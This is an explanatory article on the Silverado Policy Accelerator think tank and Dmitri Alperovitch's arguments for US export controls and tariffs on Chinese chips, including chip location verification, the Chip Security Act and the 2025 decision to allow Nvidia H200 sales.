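# Silverado Policy Accelerator and Dmitri Alperovitch's case for chip export controls on China

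## Who founded Silverado and who runs it

Silverado Policy Accelerator is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on American competitiveness in security, trade, energy and technology, with China as the main rival. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, started it with Maureen Hinman, a former US trade official. It has about a dozen staff.

Alperovitch chairs Silverado and regularly argues in the American debate that China should not be able to buy advanced AI chips. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), he told a House committee that both countries have talented researchers and plenty of money, but that a shortage of processing power holds China back. If he is right, rules on chip sales are among the strongest tools Washington has, though how strictly to use them is still unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group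 note of 2 December 2026, the analysts Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and think a middle path is more likely than either.

### Chips and the rules on selling them

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell are mentioned most often. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve its outputs. Most of that work is multiplication that can be done in parallel, and an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once.

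Compute is the processing power available for training and running models. Alperovitch says it depends on how many chips a country has, how powerful they are and how well they work together. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so thousands of chips have to pass results to each other quickly. A chip's memory and connections therefore matter as well as its raw speed.

A country needs chipmaking equipment to make such chips, and most of it comes from firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The best-known are lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light. An older type uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and a skilled manufacturer can print finer circuits with it than its designers intended by printing one layer in several passes, though this costs more and causes more defects.

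Chipmakers label their manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Legacy chips, which Silverado calls foundational chips, are made with older processes and go into cars, appliances and weapons. For chips that do calculations, the US CHIPS Act of 2022 sets the cutoff at 28 nanometres. Washington fears that China will get AI chips, but its concern about legacy chips is that everyone else will come to depend on China for them.

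An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them. An exporter has to check the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use, because any of these can trigger a licence requirement. BIS sets performance thresholds for AI chips, and a chip above them needs a licence to go to China. BIS reviews licence applications with other departments. Its rules set the starting point for each review, which may be a presumption of refusal or a case-by-case judgement.

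A licence requirement differs from a ban because an administration can approve many chip exports under it, or none, without changing the rule. Much of the later fight over Nvidia's sales is about that discretion.

US export rules also apply to some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can claim authority over a foreign-made item if its manufacturer used certain US technology or software. Without this rule, the controls would not cover many chips, since Nvidia designs its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan.

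The rules on recipients often cause confusion. BIS keeps a list of military end users, organisations it links to foreign armed forces, and exporters need a licence to send them specified goods. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies under a law known as Section 1260H. That list mainly affects who can do business with the Pentagon and does not by itself create a licence requirement. Alperovitch conflates the two lists in his statement. He describes Tencent, the Chinese technology company, as a military end user designated by the Defense Department, and cites the 1260H list in a footnote. His proposal to bar all electronics sales to such companies would therefore change the law more than his wording suggests.

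A licence covers the sale of a chip, but BIS has a limited view of where the chip goes afterwards. Smugglers exploit this through transshipment, sending goods through a third country to hide that China is the destination. The government can prosecute them, which is slow and requires a high standard of proof, or it can impose civil penalties, such as fines and the loss of export privileges, on less evidence.

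### From hacking investigations to policy

Alperovitch came to chip policy through his work on Chinese espionage. In 2010 and 2011 he led the team at the security company McAfee that investigated and named three Chinese hacking campaigns, according to the Belfer Center's biographical page, *Dmitri Alperovitch*. Operation Aurora hit Google and about two dozen other companies, Night Dragon targeted oil and gas firms, and Shady RAT reached at least 72 organisations, including defence contractors and the United Nations.

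Alperovitch co-founded CrowdStrike in 2011 and became its chief technology officer. *CrowdStrike Co-Founder Dmitri Alperovitch Leaves To Launch Nonprofit*, in the trade magazine CRN, credits him with designing the architecture of Falcon, the company's main product. CrowdStrike (2020) announced his departure on 19 February that year, and he wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted to bring a "venture approach" to security and foreign policy.

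Alperovitch later served as a special adviser to the Defense Department, joined the Homeland Security Advisory Council in 2022, and was one of the first members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that examined major hacks. He was deputy chair of the board's inquiry into a 2023 break-in at Microsoft by hackers linked to the Chinese government. The hackers read the email of Gina Raimondo, who oversaw BIS as Commerce Secretary at the time. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards in January 2025, and ICDS's *Dmitri Alperovitch*, a biography from an Estonian think tank, describes his advisory work in the past tense.

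Alperovitch's company roles are at three security and IT software firms, none of which makes chips. He chairs the board of Automox, sits on the board of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, and is a board observer at Sublime Security, an email security firm. According to his biography from FPRI, a foreign policy institute in Philadelphia, he also founded a cybersecurity institute at Johns Hopkins University, co-wrote the book *World on the Brink* (2024), and hosts Silverado's podcast, Geopolitics Decanted, whose subjects include semiconductors.

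### Founding, launch and staff

Accounts differ on whether Silverado began in 2020, February 2021 or March 2021, but the dates are consistent if its founding is distinguished from its launch. A sister organisation, the Silverado Policy Accelerator Action Fund, began its first tax period on 18 May 2020, according to the filing reproduced in Siviq's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Action Fund*. Holdings' *Silverado Policy Accelerator Inc* shows that Silverado itself received its tax exemption in November 2020. On 10 February 2021, Alperovitch introduced himself to a House committee as founder of a new policy organisation (*Homeland Cybersecurity*, 2021). Silverado says it launched that month. The March date probably comes from a March interview, The Record's *CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch on his new policy accelerator*, in which he said Silverado had launched less than a month earlier.

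Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Silverado Organization*, its newest full staff list, from February 2026, lists Alperovitch as co-founder and chairman and Hinman as co-founder and executive chair. Sarah Stewart is chief executive, Andrew David runs research and analysis, and Debra Delay is chief operating officer. Two vice presidents divide the policy work, with John Corrigan responsible for trade and industrial strategy and Mahnaz Khan for critical supply chains. Stewart, David, Corrigan and Khan still held those posts in late November 2026.

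The founders' titles vary between sources. Alperovitch signed his April 2026 testimony as executive chairman, but Silverado Policy Accelerator's notice of the same hearing, *Silverado Co-Founder Dmitri Alperovitch Testifies Before U.S. House Select Committee*, lists him as co-chairman. Tax filings show more clearly who does the daily work. Both founders reported working 15 hours a week without pay in 2024, and Stewart reported 40 hours.

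Stewart's background is in trade law. From 2013 to 2018 she worked at the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates American trade agreements, and led the talks on the environment chapter of the agreement with Mexico and Canada. Immediately before Silverado, she ran Amazon's public policy work on US trade policy and export controls, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's speaker biography, *Sarah Stewart*. Hinman came from the same part of the trade office, where she was director for environment and natural resources. She had earlier promoted American environmental technology at the Commerce Department, according to Silverado's page *Maureen Hinman*. Silverado therefore combines a chairman who spent his career on Chinese hacking with managers who know tariffs and trade negotiations, which helps explain why it publishes on legacy chips and import data as well as on AI.

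### The accelerator method

Alperovitch told The Record in 2021 that clever people at think tanks write reports and nobody acts on them. He said this was partly because think tanks are reluctant to work on legislative detail, whether for fear of losing their nonprofit status or because of who funds them. He wanted Silverado to take promising ideas, its own or other people's, and work out which office would act, under what authority, whether by statute or executive order, and who would object.

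Alperovitch also wanted Silverado to work only on ideas with some political momentum. One idea he ruled out was a federal body to investigate cyberattacks the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. He thought it might be a great idea but would not happen soon. Within a year, the Department of Homeland Security had set up the Cyber Safety Review Board on roughly that model, and he was a member.

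Silverado now describes its method as a loop of research, policy design, consensus-building and implementation. In 2021 its programme covered three areas: cybersecurity, trade and industrial security, and a mixture of environmental and economic security. By 2026 it covered four: national security, trade and industrial security, energy and resource security, and cybersecurity and AI.

Silverado uses a Strategic Council of outside advisers to test ideas and refine strategy. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Strategic Council* lists 55 advisers under two honorary chairs, David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, and Malcolm Turnbull, the former prime minister of Australia. Jamieson Greer left the council to join the Trump administration, where he became US Trade Representative. Jonathan Ward, another former member, also joined the administration. These ties give Silverado access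 to officials, but they don't show that either man follows its advice in office.

### Money and interests

Silverado's budget has grown every year since its launch, according to figures republished by Intellispect and Grantable from Form 990, the annual return that US nonprofits file with the tax authorities.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $500,100 | $759,700 | Intellispect |
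| 2022 | $1,385,788 | $1,454,143 | Grantable |
| 2023 | $2,421,060 | $2,385,540 | Grantable |
| 2024 | $3,121,842 | $2,690,862 | Grantable |

Stewart earned $225,000 in 2024, and the four other full-year employees listed in the filing earned between $148,000 and about $195,000. Silverado gave $150,000 in grants that year, including $100,000 to the Aspen Institute. Intellispect's more detailed version of the 2022 return shows no government grants and no fees to outside lobbyists. The Action Fund is a type of nonprofit that may lobby more freely than a charity, but it held only $100 at the end of 2020.

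Silverado's description of itself on its website lists no funders. Cause IQ's *Silverado Policy Accelerator* identifies one, the American Endowment Foundation, whose grant of $1.38 million equals all the contributions Silverado received in 2022. Cause IQ also recorded a separate grant of about $1.51 million from the same foundation. The foundation manages donor-advised funds, in which a donor pays into an account and recommends a recipient, and the foundation makes the grant in its own name. These records therefore reveal little about where the money originally came from. The Grantable figures for 2023 and 2024 identify no donors. Alperovitch told The Record that Silverado has no commercial stake in the policies it works on. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it against a list of donors.

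Some of Silverado's advisers work for companies that chip policy affects. The council includes a director of trade policy at Micron, which makes memory chips and has Chinese competitors, and people from Google, Amazon Web Services and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jennifer Prescott, the council member from Amazon Web Services, appears to be the same Jennifer Prescott who sits unpaid on Silverado's board. Google and Amazon design AI chips, buy Nvidia's in quantity and rent out compute. A ban on sales to China could leave more Nvidia chips for American buyers, but the customer checks that Alperovitch wants for cloud companies would add to Google's and Amazon's costs. None of the companies with people on the council appears as a donor on the council page or in the published filing data.

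## 2021 to 2024: from chip subsidies to a strategy against China

Silverado's early work on chips was mainly about making more of them in the United States. In February 2022 Congress was preparing to spend $52 billion on domestic chipmaking under the CHIPS Act, and Stewart and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (another Washington think tank) proposed conditions for the money. In *How Congress Can Ensure CHIPS Act Funding Advances National Security Interests* (2022), they supported the subsidies but thought the bills gave the Commerce Department too little direction on how to spend them.

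They wanted an independent forecast of American chip needs and world supply over the next five, ten and twenty years. The department would then apply a "strategic benefit" test to each application, favouring chips that the country had to make at home, either to stay ahead technologically or because some users needed a secure domestic source. Applicants would disclose in confidence their business in China and any Chinese subsidies, and officials would ask whether the company was, on balance, shifting its investment towards the United States.

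For a project that passed, officials would calculate how much money it needed to compete with a plant abroad and cap the grant at that amount. According to an industry-supported estimate, an American plant cost about 30 percent more than one in competing countries, and foreign subsidies accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the gap. Kilcrease and Stewart wanted the department to check those numbers itself. They also thought complete self-sufficiency was neither realistic nor necessary, because allies could safely supply many kinds of chip. Silverado later moved partly away from that view.

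The final law provided $39 billion for factory incentives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that housed the programme, says companies that took the money could not materially expand chipmaking in countries of concern for ten years. That condition is close to what the essay proposed, but the bills already contained limits on helping adversaries when the essay was published, so its influence is hard to judge.

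### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued rules covering chips, manufacturing equipment and know-how. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* describes them as effectively an embargo on technology for making advanced chips or supercomputers in China. The rules also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production at certain Chinese plants, wherever the equipment came from. BIS kept case-by-case review for foreign-run plants in China. Within days, American equipment suppliers stopped installing machines in Chinese factories and withdrew their workers.

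Washington had previously tried to keep chips from the Chinese military while allowing civilian sales. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains why Washington abandoned that approach for the best AI chips. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, so selling to a civilian buyer gave little assurance that the chips would stay out of military hands. The new rules applied even to an American company running a data centre in China. BIS tightened them in October 2023, after companies found ways around the performance thresholds, and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

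Alperovitch and Stewart discussed the original rules that October on Silverado's podcast with Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration. The episode's title, "How America Pulled the Plug on China's Chips Sector", fits the advanced end of the industry better than the rest, because a Chinese company could still buy equipment to make 28-nanometre chips for cars. Two months later, Wolf and Martijn Rasser warned in an article that Chinese dominance of such chips could become a serious supply chain weakness, and Stewart later cited them.

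### The case against dependence on legacy chips

Silverado addressed this gap in October 2023 with *Foundational Fabs* ("fabs" are chip factories). The paper combined data on factory capacity and state investment with published prices, and covered the industry from design to packaging. China had 22 percent of world capacity for making chips on 200-millimetre wafers (silicon discs) in 2023, and the same share for 300-millimetre wafers in 2022. The number of Chinese design firms rose from 736 in 2015 to 3,243 in 2022. For some products, Chinese suppliers charged 20 to more than 30 percent less than foreign competitors.

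According to the study, foundational chips account for about three-quarters of capacity at the world's foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies. In *Dominance by Design*, her testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Stewart (2025) puts China's share of foundational capacity in 2023 at more than 30 percent, though estimates vary. Her updated figures for Chinese state support are more than $50 billion from the first two phases of the national chip investment fund, $47 billion planned for a third, and about $45 billion through provincial funds, in addition to cheap land and tax breaks.

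Silverado links these subsidies to American export controls. It argues that a company with a state shareholder can keep adding factories when a private competitor would have to stop for lack of profit. Capacity outgrows demand, prices fall, and foreign companies lose sales and cancel investments. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers then have few suppliers outside China. Beijing can threaten to withhold ordinary chips if Washington tightens its controls on advanced ones, so Silverado treats cheap chips as part of the AI competition. Stewart likened American policy to stopping China from making carbon fibre while letting it corner the market in aluminium, a comparison borrowed from an April 2024 Washington Post article by Alperovitch.

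There is good evidence that Chinese suppliers charge low prices, though the usual discount is smaller than Silverado's headline figure. A BIS survey from December 2024, which Stewart cites, found that Chinese foundries were cheaper for 72 percent of comparable products, with a median difference of 10 percent. Taiwanese executives told the Taipei Times (2025) that Chinese foundries undercut them because they had state funding and would accept thin margins. The most striking case is silicon carbide, a material for power chips. Wolfspeed, an American company, had 53 percent of the market in 2022 and 34 percent in 2024, while Chinese suppliers offered wafers for as little as $500 that Wolfspeed had sold for $1,500 two years earlier. But Stewart notes that some customers switched because they wanted local suppliers, so subsidies do not explain every lost sale.

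Overcapacity is more disputed. Stewart cites a forecast that supply of 22- and 28-nanometre chips will exceed demand by 230 percent in 2027, but says that more extensive data are hard to get. Rhodium Group found the figures on factory utilisation inconclusive. CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China* argues that legacy chips are very different from solar panels and electric cars, the usual precedents. Legacy chips include microcontrollers, image sensors and power chips, and spare capacity for one type doesn't necessarily flood the market for another. CSIS's *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity* adds that growing demand requires long-term investment, and that the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea subsidise chipmaking too. The price war also hurts China. Caixin's *Sanctions Spark Race to Bottom for China's Lower-End Chipmakers* (2024) reported that some Chinese companies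 had resorted to lower-quality materials to survive it.

American dependence on Chinese chips is even harder to establish. In 2024 China supplied only 5 percent of US chip imports by value, or $2.1 billion, but 34 percent by number. Most of those 15 billion parts were simple components such as diodes and transistors. BIS found that chips from Chinese foundries made up less than 2 percent of sales by the American chip suppliers it surveyed. But the import figures exclude chips inside finished goods, and half of the companies in the survey could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries. Dependence may be greater than these figures show, but nobody has measured it.

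Beijing has already used such leverage with minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new chip controls. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on minerals. This is the best support for Silverado's argument, because a supply threat apparently won a concession on AI chips. But China dominates the processing of many critical minerals, and it is far from dominating legacy chips.

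### From allied controls to tariffs on components

*Foundational Fabs* recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agree to control older chipmaking equipment as well as the newest. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Think Tank Calls for Multilateral Export Controls Over Low-Level Chip Tools* (2023), Silverado insisted that the United States should not act alone and should help equipment makers find other customers. The United States could offer allies joint projects, some with CHIPS Act incentives. Silverado also wanted American investors to notify the government of any stake in a Chinese maker of foundational chips.

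This was a lot to ask of allies, since China imported $49.2 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than twice as much as Taiwan, the next largest importer. According to Fortune (2024), new sanctions on mature chips could be more than countries whose companies still sold to Chinese factories would accept. By June 2025, Stewart was open to putting more pressure on allies. She suggested offering Japan and the Netherlands lower tariffs and, if that failed, using the foreign direct product rule to block their companies' sales to China.

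Silverado's other main proposal was a tariff on chips inside finished goods. In May 2024 the Biden administration doubled the tariff on Chinese chips from 25 to 50 percent, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* recounts. A tariff on chips imported on their own misses most of the trade, because a Chinese chip usually arrives inside a phone, a car or a washing machine. In *Silverado Submits Comments to USTR on Section 301 Tariffs* (2024), Silverado asked the US Trade Representative for tariffs on chips designed by a Chinese-controlled company and made in China, whether or not they were inside another product. Stewart repeated the case for component tariffs to the trade office in March 2025, and Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Acts, Policies, and Practices Related to Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2025) describes such a system as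 workable if industry helps to design it.

In the version Stewart gave the commission that June, customs would charge the tariff only on the value of the chips in a product and would determine their origin by the location of the chip factory. She also suggested covering chips from any country exposed to Chinese disruption, because a tariff on China alone would mostly shift orders to other Asian suppliers. That would presumably include chips from Taiwan. This was a clear change from the 2022 essay, which described chips from allies as often as good as American ones.

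Stewart paired the tariff with a discount for American chips. Her example is a $100 product that contains $10 of them. With a multiplier of four, customs would take $40 off the product's value, so a 10 percent tariff on the whole product would cost $6 instead of $10. BIS (2023) estimated that manufacturing chips in the United States may cost 30 to 45 percent more than elsewhere. If prices follow costs, $10 of American chips would replace foreign chips worth roughly $7 to $7.70, and the $4 tariff saving would exceed the price difference of about $2.30 to $3. With a 5 percent tariff, the saving would be only $2, less than the price difference. The incentive depends heavily on the underlying tariff and the multiplier.

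Importers would also have to find out where each chip came from, which many cannot do now. Stewart proposed a "Know Your Chip" law that would require them to trace their chips, starting with the riskiest products. The law could be useful even without a tariff, because it would supply the missing evidence on dependence.

American chipmakers share Silverado's worry but are more cautious about the remedy. The Semiconductor Industry Association, their trade body, told the trade office that China had used the same methods in steel, solar panels and batteries, but urged the office to approach each step of its investigation carefully (SIA 2025). It had earlier warned, in a statement the South China Morning Post reported, that losing access to Chinese customers could undermine the CHIPS Act. Kilcrease and Gertz have since proposed a different approach, a "chips club" of allied countries with a common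 tariff policy that would favour chips made by members. This would keep the 2022 essay's preference for allied supply, but it would require governments to agree on tariffs, subsidies and investment rules.

### *World on the Brink* and the part chips play in deterrence

Alperovitch's own argument goes well beyond trade. In *World on the Brink*, his April 2024 book with the journalist Garrett Graff, he argues that the United States and China are in a second Cold War that began around 2014. In a review published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the political scientist Peter Harris describes the book's four-part strategy: expand American and allied innovation while restricting China's, rearm, strengthen alliances, and reduce commitments in Europe and the Middle East.

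Alperovitch thinks this rivalry could become a war over Taiwan. The Bulwark's *How to Deter a Dragon* quotes his line that "Taiwan is the Berlin of Cold War II". He wants the United States to keep persuading China not to invade until China no longer has a realistic chance of success, much as American presidents protected West Berlin without fighting over it.

The book calls for moving some advanced chip production back to the United States while slowing China's progress. Controls on advanced chips would hold back Chinese weapons, and American factories would soften the shock if an invasion cut off supplies from Taiwan. The historian Chris Miller told the House Select Committee on the CCP that China's growing self-sufficiency in legacy chips weakens the economic deterrent to war, since China would lose less from an invasion if it no longer needed imported chips.

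Miller's point is a problem for Alperovitch because export controls give China another reason to become self-sufficient. Steinfeld accepts that the controls have hurt China's chip industry but argues that they also push Chinese companies and officials to invest in replacements. Alperovitch's strategy therefore works best if the controls weaken China's military faster than they reduce the country's need for foreign chips.

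In *Tackling the China Challenge in a World on the Brink*, CIA veteran Martin Petersen admired the book's practical policy advice but suspected that China would find many ways around restrictions on advanced technology. The Bulwark's reviewer agreed with the book about the new Cold War but thought that pulling back from Europe and the Middle East would encourage aggression there. Harris found the endgame unclear because the first Cold War ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union, while the book does not settle whether China must reform or merely accept a smaller role. This also leaves open when, if ever, the chip controls could end.

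### What the first Cold War shows about export controls

Alperovitch has since applied the comparison to AI chips, likening their sale to China to selling supercomputers or rockets to the Soviets. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used a body called CoCom to agree on technologies they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the Texas National Security Review, finds that these controls expanded, leaked and strained alliances.

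The West was also less strict than Alperovitch's comparison suggests. In the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved their missile guidance. American and West German companies helped build the most advanced Soviet chip plant. Alperovitch could fairly reply that these sales were mistakes Washington should not repeat.

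Smuggling and espionage were harder to prevent. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB officers were working to steal foreign technology. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

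Controls may still have delayed the Soviet Union. The Pentagon official in charge of them estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, and the economist Philip Hanson thought that CoCom had "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. A delay of that length would be valuable in AI, where capabilities change greatly within a year. But the study attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not use foreign technology well. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing and improving foreign technology, so the same controls might delay China less.

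Export controls tend to expand, which is a particular problem for Silverado's proposals. CoCom's lists grew as officials found military uses for civilian technology and politicians competed to look tough. By the 1980s the Pentagon was defending controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. *Hard Then, Harder Now* sees the same pressure in today's concern about legacy chips, which it calls an economic issue rather than a military one. Silverado disputes that distinction, and the quarrel over minerals lends its view some support. But Stewart's 2025 testimony also suggested a law that could reach far beyond chips, allowing temporary export bans in any sector of the Made in China 2025 plan, even for widely available technology.

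Longer lists also require more from allies. When Washington grew frustrated with CoCom's enforcement, it applied its own controls to allied companies, which caused political crises with their governments. Stewart's fallback of blocking Japanese and Dutch equipment sales carries the same risk. The risk may be greater now because Japan and the Netherlands have much more trade with China to lose than CoCom's members had with the Soviet Union.

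## 2025: checking where chips are, and the fight over Nvidia's H200

By 2025, restricted AI chips were getting past export controls, as restricted goods had under CoCom. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimated that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled each year. BIS had so few resources that a crackdown was almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, a technical check of which country an exported AI chip is in.

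In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had already compared several ways to check where chips are. Alperovitch posted his own version of the idea in a thread on X on 16 July 2025. In April 2026, he told the House committee that chip designers could adopt it easily, without putting GPS receivers or communications hardware inside the chip.

### How the location check would work

The designer would store a private key, a secret number, in each new AI chip. The chip can use this key to sign a message, and the exporter can confirm which chip signed it without learning the key. The exporter would also record the country to which it sold each chip.

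After the sale, the chip would periodically make an authenticated connection to the exporter's server through its host computer. GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the usual form of such a check, in which the chip signs a fresh challenge each time. The server would then look up the country of the connection's internet address and compare it with the sales record. It would also measure the delay in the replies to catch connections relayed through another country. If a buyer's chips stopped reporting, investigators would ask the buyer why.

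If a chip sold to a data centre in Singapore connects from a Singaporean address and replies at normal speed, nothing happens. If it connects from a Chinese address, investigators have a lead. A smuggler could relay the connection through Singapore to disguise the address, but every message would then also have to travel to China and back. Alperovitch put the added delay at 40 to 300 milliseconds, so if a chip actually in Singapore replies in 10 milliseconds, a relayed reply would take 50 to 310.

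This works best with a server near Singapore. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip between California and Singapore takes at least 135 milliseconds and varies with traffic. An extra 40 milliseconds would be much harder to spot from California.

A chip that stops responding is harder to interpret, because it may have broken or a company may have moved it or taken it offline. One such chip means little, but if 800 of a buyer's 1,000 chips stop responding a month after delivery, someone should visit. The scheme also covers only new chips, so it would not find the ones that smugglers have already taken to China.

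Other proposals rely only on how quickly a chip replies to servers at known locations, often called landmarks. If a landmark in Singapore receives a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres, because no signal could have travelled further and back in that time. Mainland China is almost twice as far away, so the chip cannot be there, though it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network also causes delays. Alperovitch's address check identifies a country but is easier to fool, so the two methods would work well together.

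Both depend on the key staying secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a May 2026 paper, points out that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. It proposes identifying each chip by small quirks of its hardware instead.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Bill Huizenga, its lead sponsor in the House, offered a version for the annual defence bill in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let Commerce accept on-site audits, attestations from a trusted operator that all its chips are accounted for, timing checks with a landmark server, or another method it finds reliable. Alperovitch's check could qualify under the last option.

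The amendment does not let Commerce require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a set area. It also does not let Commerce require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, so Commerce could not order a designer to add keys to chips that lack them. That may not matter much, since GeoComply describes such keys as part of an advanced chip's core architecture.

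A more serious gap is that companies may not have to report failed checks. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 required a rule obliging companies to tell BIS whenever a check could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" include this duty but does not have to. Alperovitch's scheme is meant to produce leads, but without this duty an exporter could notice that hundreds of chips had stopped responding and not report it.

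Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, also found that the deadline for basic checks had lengthened from 180 days in the May 2025 bill to a year. Improved checks might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman objects that the audits are only "periodic" and argues that inspectors should arrive unannounced or at very short notice, so that a buyer has no time to hide evidence.

The chip industry's main public objection is that the technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond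 to requests for confirmation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s. These accounts make it hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible, though a prototype doesn't show how well it would work across a million chips.

At that scale, false readings become a practical problem. If exporters had a million chips abroad and the check wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, there would be 10,000 false alarms. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expects the Act to create work for about ten more BIS employees. Those employees could probably handle the alarms if they sorted them by buyer, because a diverted shipment would set off many from the same buyer at once.

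The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would spend $12 million through 2031, but it does not estimate what the checks would cost Nvidia. It found that private costs would stay below $214 million a year, but that finding covers only the duty to supply information on request, because the office does not count new conditions on export licences as a mandate. Huizenga's version would let Commerce waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much.

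Another concern is whether buyers would trust chips that can be tracked. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, saying American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Congress had not passed a tracking law at that point, so Chinese suspicion did not depend on one. But a legal duty to track chips could make the accusation more believable to buyers elsewhere, and badly written tracking software could give hackers a way in.

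Alperovitch replies that the check is an investigative tool, which gives exporters and perhaps BIS more data but cannot stop a chip from working. False readings are therefore tolerable, because they lead to questions rather than shutting down a data centre. His reply won't reassure buyers who don't want an American company to know where their machines are.

The House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. By July, Senate leaders planned to include it in their defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, according to *Tech* (2026), a report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The White House opposed all three, Semafor reported in August, even though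 its AI Action Plan had supported location verification a year earlier.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last agreement the sponsors needed, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law.

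### Trump allows H200 sales

Location checks help enforce a ban only if the government still wants it. On 8 December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Hours earlier, a federal prosecutor in Texas had announced a case about smuggled H100s and H200s.

Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, who has joined Silverado's Strategic Council. Schneider agreed with him on almost everything. Listeners therefore hear Nvidia's arguments only from two of the company's critics, and those arguments deserve a better presentation.

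Alperovitch worried most about Chinese military use of the chips. The administration's AI plan calls for the American armed forces to adopt AI aggressively, and he saw no reason to help China do the same. Chinese companies could already use Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but Chinese intelligence agencies can't put classified data on a public cloud abroad. He argued that once the chips are in China, the state can take them from private companies for military networks.

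Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China's military will get the chips it needs anyway and would not trust American technology with sensitive work. The regulator's complaints about the H20 lend some support to his claim about trust. His claim about supply may be stronger, since an army probably needs far fewer chips than a company serving hundreds of millions of users, and smugglers can fill small orders. In that case a sales ban would directly hurt China's AI companies more than its army, though the army could still suffer indirectly if it relies on those companies' models.

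Alperovitch was just as frank about the commercial motive, saying he would "rather kneecap Chinese competitors" so that American companies could succeed. Chinese companies already had cheaper power, and he did not want to relieve their shortage of compute as well. One reader objected under the interview that trade is not zero-sum, and that American industry suffers most when it is shielded from competition, as General Motors was. The commercial argument also makes it harder to win allies' support, because Japan and the Netherlands have less reason to join controls that help American companies win customers than controls that weaken China's military.

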